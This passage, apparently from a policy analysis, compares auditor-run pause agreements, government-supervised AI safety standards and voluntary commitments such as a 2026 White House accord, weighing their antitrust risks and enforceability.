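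Each developer could instead sign a contract with an independent auditor, who would decide when the developers pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still delay another's product. A fixed end date, which only the auditor could extend, would make the arrangement harder to use as a cartel. The arrangement would still do little good if an equally capable developer did not sign and took the signatories' customers.

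**Government-supervised standards** largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. They can also bind developers that would not sign a voluntary agreement. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators discussed a draft in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so a weak federal standard could leave some people with less protection than they have now.

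The government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Those measures leave companies free to compete on price and release dates, so they pose less danger to competition than a joint delay. But a company that breaks a voluntary commitment may suffer only damage to its reputation. In November, Amodei called for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. Embedded evaluators could check whether every company was keeping to a limit and tell the regulator when the danger that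 justified it had passed.
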